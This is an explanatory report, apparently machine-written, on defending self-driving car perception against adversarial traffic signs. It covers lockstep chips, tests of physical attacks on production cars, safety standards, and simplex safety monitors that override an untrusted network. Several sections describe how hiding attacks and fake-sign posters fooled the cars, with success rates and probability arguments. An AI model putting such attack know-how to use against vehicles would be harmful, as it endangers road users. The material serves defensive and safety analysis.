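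Some circuits useful for adversarial defense may end up in car chips for other reasons. The CeCaS accelerator has optional modules that randomly drop or disturb activations or weights. They are meant for running a network several times and measuring how much its answers vary, so that the car can ignore very uncertain ones. Gutermann and colleagues cite evidence that this also protects against random hardware faults. DNNShield also relies on dropping a random share of the weights, so similar modules might support it with little extra chip area. The additional passes would still take time, and the CeCaS paper does not test adversarial examples.

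None of these comparisons includes price. Designers report area as a percentage of a research accelerator or as a number of FPGA cells, and neither can be converted into the price of a production chip. Sali and colleagues put the cost of Tesla's camera-based system at around $15,000 but do not separate the cost of the computer from that of the cameras and software. The costs of design, testing and safety certification are also unknown, and for a small circuit they could well exceed the cost of the silicon.

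A fair test would give both options the same chip area and processing time per frame, then attack each with full knowledge of its design. None of the defence circuits described here has been tested this way.

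## What production cars use and what safety rules require

Carmakers already devote chip area to protection. The circuits they document guard against hardware faults and software tampering, and chips from several manufacturers contain the same parts.

### Inside current driving computers

Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues presented Tesla's driving computer at the Hot Chips conference in 2019. The computer has two identical main chips and redundant power supplies, and it receives images over redundant paths from cameras with overlapping views. Each chip contains two accelerators, each with 9,216 multiply-accumulate units. According to WikiChip, a small safety processor checks whether the two chips produced matching driving plans before it lets a plan reach the steering and brakes. TeslaMagz reports that the newer AI4 computer also runs the same tasks on two chips, and that one takes over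 if the other fails.

Tesla's safety processor has two cores in lockstep. Arm's *Comparing Lock-Step Redundant Execution Versus Split-Lock Technologies* explains that in lockstep, both cores run the same code and a circuit compares their outputs in every clock cycle. A difference means something may have gone wrong, and the system's designer decides how the system responds.

NVIDIA's Orin chip has four pairs of lockstep cores. NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes a separate section of the chip that has its own power supply, runs safety functions, and collects error reports from the rest of the chip. NVIDIA's *Safety Extensions for NSR* also describes error-correcting main memory and built-in hardware tests. For highly automated cars, NVIDIA puts two of its newer Thor chips on one board. Renesas' *R-Car V4H* lists three lockstep cores, and Texas Instruments offers lockstep as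 an option on a driver-assistance processor.

The Texas Instruments chip also has secure boot, which checks a cryptographic signature before the software starts, and firewalls that separate programs from one another. Tesla's chip likewise runs only code that Tesla has signed. These measures make it harder to install a corrupted model or run hostile software alongside it. Error-correcting memory is meant to catch bits that flip after start-up, which a signature check at start-up would not detect.

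None of these documents describes a circuit that defends against adversarial images. Tesla's accelerator has eight basic instructions, each of which moves data, does ordinary neural-network arithmetic or stops the program. Duplicate chips don't provide this defense either, because two chips that run the same model on the same manipulated image will produce the same wrong answer. Manufacturers publish only part of their designs, so an undocumented circuit could exist.

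NVIDIA relies on varied software and sensors. Its driving software runs more than 20 neural networks at once, tracks objects over many frames and combines cameras with radar, lidar and ultrasound. The extra sensors do not help with signs, which only the cameras can read.

The newest security hardware addresses a different threat, physical attacks on the chip. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) describes chips that will not start if someone has tampered with a protective layer on the back of the silicon. They also detect voltage disturbances of the kind attackers use to cause errors. AMD is aiming them at defence, infrastructure and finance, and expects the first samples in the second half of 2027.

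### Four cars and thirty attacks

The first published success against a commercial car was *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS 2025. They tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years against three published methods of hiding a sign from the recognition system. They prepared each attack on two public research models, printed the result and drove each car past it three times. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

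| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked | Does the car remember signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, and both worked in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research models.

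The last column shows which cars store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, a feature that Wang and colleagues discovered during the tests. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right place, whereas ordinary tracking software typically forgets an object within three seconds.

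This memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because one clear view is enough for the car to store it. Suppose a car has n separate chances to recognise a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p. If the chances are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and plants a fake one 97% of the time. A test that averages over frames would give both attacks a 50% success rate.

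Wang and colleagues consider memory a major reason for the low success rate. When they applied a similar calculation to six research models, the average success of the three hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. But their results on the cars fit this explanation poorly, because C1 resisted every attack without such memory and the only car that was fooled has it. Poor transfer from the research models to the manufacturers' unknown models probably matters at least as much. Map data cannot explain the low success rate, since the signs stood on the roof of a car park.

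An attack that works 20% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about half of all tests, so a single zero in the table is weak evidence that a car resists the attack. The cars also drove at only 5 mph and took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 25 mph they would have taken 4.5 seconds and had fewer chances to detect the sign, so hiding it might have been easier. The attackers also had not tried their attacks on these cars beforehand.

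### Fake signs work much better

If memory helps an attacker who plants signs, such attacks should work well on real cars, and they did in the one recent test. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that resemble street art or logos but that a model classifies as traffic signs. They drove two production cars past the posters ten times per scenario. In 97% of runs, a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning appeared on the car's display.

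Two of the researchers had also worked on the NDSS study, and the team followed that study's procedure for clearing the cars' memory between runs, so lax testing is unlikely to explain the difference. The posters' disguise was imperfect. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the posters for the real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, but only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

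The test recorded what the cars displayed but not whether they braked. Ma and colleagues examined braking in simulation, where a car stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten runs but never for any of three older attacks. They attribute the difference to distance, because the car recognised their poster from about 30 metres and one of the older ones only from about 15.

Software defences did not solve the problem. Rounding the image's colours to fewer bits did not help. This is a discouraging sign for defences based on low precision, although rounding colours is not the same as changing the arithmetic inside the chip. One patch detector cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the protected model then recognised only 4% of genuine signs.

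An attack's success or failure against a perception model may not show how it will affect driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail but had no effect on driving once tracking, planning and control were included. It also cites road-surface patches that made lane-centring systems steer out of the lane before a driver could react.

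These results give mixed support for special chips. Ordinary cars resist most published hiding attacks without any defence circuit, partly because of a memory that needs almost no computing power. They are vulnerable to fake signs, but a chip with random arithmetic might make this worse. If a fake sign has a 10% chance of fooling the chip on each independent draw and one success is enough, the attacker has a 41% chance of succeeding within five draws. A rule that rejects a 5 km/h limit on a motorway would be far cheaper than a new processor, and a car that required several consistent readings before storing a sign would also be harder to fool. Nobody has tested a protected chip in a production car.

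### Failures on public roads

Researchers staged all the attacks described above. Records of real crashes are harder to interpret. In a series of 16 accidents, for example, Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated in *PaniCar* whether flashing lights could have contributed. They filmed a car with emergency lights through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and ran the video through four public object detectors. With the lights off, one detector identified the car with 98% confidence. With the lights on, its confidence dropped to 3% in some frames.

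The experiment did not include Tesla's own model, and driver distraction was already known to be a primary cause of the crashes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, told Feldman and colleagues that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. An attacker could use such lights deliberately, but these crashes can be explained without an attack or a failed chip.

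A car may also give no sign that its perception has failed. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) compares the lane-keeping displays of 13 production models with the output of an independent vision system over about 11 hours of ordinary driving. In half of the longer periods when lane detection was unreliable, the car's display never showed that it had lost the lane. During these periods, when the driver was not steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more than when the display and the vision system agreed. If ordinary failures so often go unreported, a successful attack could easily go unrecorded too.

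### What the standards cover

Five documents matter most for a driving computer. The first four are industry standards. Carmakers must meet the fifth, UN Regulation 155, to sell new types of car in the countries that apply it.

| Document | What it asks for | A problem it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control of hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics | A flipped bit corrupts a steering command |
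| ISO 21448 | Control of hazards that arise although everything works as designed | A sound model overlooks a pedestrian in low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements and evidence for AI components, including their training data | The training images contain too few worn signs |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Analysis and treatment of cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life | Someone replaces the model's weights |
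| UN Regulation 155 | A cybersecurity management system, and proof that the maker has dealt with the risks to each type of car | A maker has no process for handling newly found weaknesses |

The safety standards set goals and leave the choice of circuits to the designer. An adversarial sign does not fit neatly under any one of them. The electronics work correctly, so it is not a malfunction under ISO 26262. It exposes the kind of model weakness that ISO 21448 addresses, but someone has caused it on purpose, which makes it a security problem even though nobody has broken into the car. Tesla, for example, told Feldman and colleagues that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws.

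ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. It treats design mistakes, which it calls systematic faults, separately from random hardware faults. According to NVIDIA, independent assessors found that the Orin chip meets ASIL D for systematic faults but only ASIL B for random ones. They also judged that the concept for the complete system, including the board around the chip, meets ASIL D. A main chip therefore doesn't have to meet the highest grade itself if other parts of the system catch its errors.

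For random hardware failures at ASIL D, engineers usually work with a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, so at exactly that rate

expected failures = 10⁻⁸ × 400,000,000 = 4 per year

A fleet can therefore meet the limit and still have several dangerous failures a year. The chance of a year with none would be about 2%. The limit also does not cover how often a working model may misread a sign.

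### Certifying a chip that is random by design

Safety engineers normally expect the same input to give the same output. A lockstep comparator relies on this because it treats any difference between two cores as a fault. If two accelerators each dropped random weights or chose a random precision, their outputs would constantly differ, even when both were working correctly.

In digital designs such as DNNShield and the 2-in-1 Accelerator, the computer can solve this fairly simply by giving both copies the same random numbers, which makes their results identical again. If it also records those numbers, investigators can reproduce a frame exactly after a crash. But the numbers must stay unpredictable to outsiders, or an attacker can prepare for them.

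An analogue chip's noise is physical, so two copies given the same input will produce slightly different outputs. A comparator would have to accept these small differences, and it would not detect a fault whose effect is equally small. The chip's behaviour also drifts with age and temperature, so a factory test result may no longer hold five years later.

Supporters of random hardware can answer that the evidence for any perception model is statistical. Even a repeatable network encounters scenes that nobody tested, and ISO 21448, as NVIDIA describes it, requires only that perception failures be sufficiently rare. On this view, a random chip adds one more source of variation, which testers can measure by running every scene many times.

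The argument is sound in principle, but it requires a lot of testing. If n independent trials produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, three thousand clean runs of a scene would show that the chip fails in fewer than one run in a thousand. To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a fleet would need 300 million hours without a failure. If one bad frame were enough to cause an accident, that rate would allow about one bad frame in 11 trillion at 30 frames a second. Ordinary digital accelerators avoid much of this testing because engineers can calculate their hardware failure rates from known fault rates and the share of faults that lockstep and error correction catch.

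Statistics from normal driving are weak evidence of how well a system resists attacks, because an attacker does not pick scenes at random. The safety case would need separate tests with the strongest adaptive attacks available, repeated as attacks improve.

### A simple controller in reserve

The other reply is to leave the neural network uncertified and rely on something simpler to keep the car safe. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, build on an established design with three parts:

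1. A high-performance controller, here a neural network, normally drives the vehicle. The designers assume that it cannot be trusted.
2. A safe controller can do only simple things, such as bringing the vehicle to a halt.
3. A safety monitor watches the vehicle's state and switches to the safe controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable.

The network runs under an ordinary operating system, while the monitor and the safe controller run in a separate, strongly isolated part of the same chip. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover with a camera and lidar, the monitor prevented failures caused by the network. For the rover, it enforced a safety envelope, a set of limits that can cover speed and distance to obstacles.

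This arrangement suits random hardware well because the noisy accelerator would belong to the untrusted part, and the demanding proofs would apply only to the monitor and the safe controller. Both are small programs that could run on the lockstep cores production chips already have. The arrangement would also protect the car against the network's ordinary mistakes, whatever chip the network runs on.

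Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a similar switch that reacts to signs of an attack. A detector scores how abnormal the system's behaviour is, and a verified backup module takes over if the score exceeds a threshold. A second check computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files to reveal tampering. On a small test vehicle, the two methods detected a blinded depth camera and altered perception software.

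If the monitor gets its obstacle data from the camera model under attack, it may not trigger the backup, so it needs a separate source such as radar or lidar. Stopping the car is not always safe. NVIDIA notes that a driver-assistance system can return control to the driver after a failure, whereas a more automated car has to keep operating until it reaches a state of minimal risk. On a motorway, that may mean driving to the hard shoulder, which requires working perception.

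Signs remain the hardest case. A monitor that measures speed and distance can stop a car from hitting a truck, but it cannot detect that the car has misread a speed limit of 30 as 80. Nesti and colleagues suggest that defences against adversarial inputs could be added to the monitor, but leave this to future work. Without such defences, a car that missed a hidden stop sign would drive into the junction, and the monitor would react only once another vehicle came into range.
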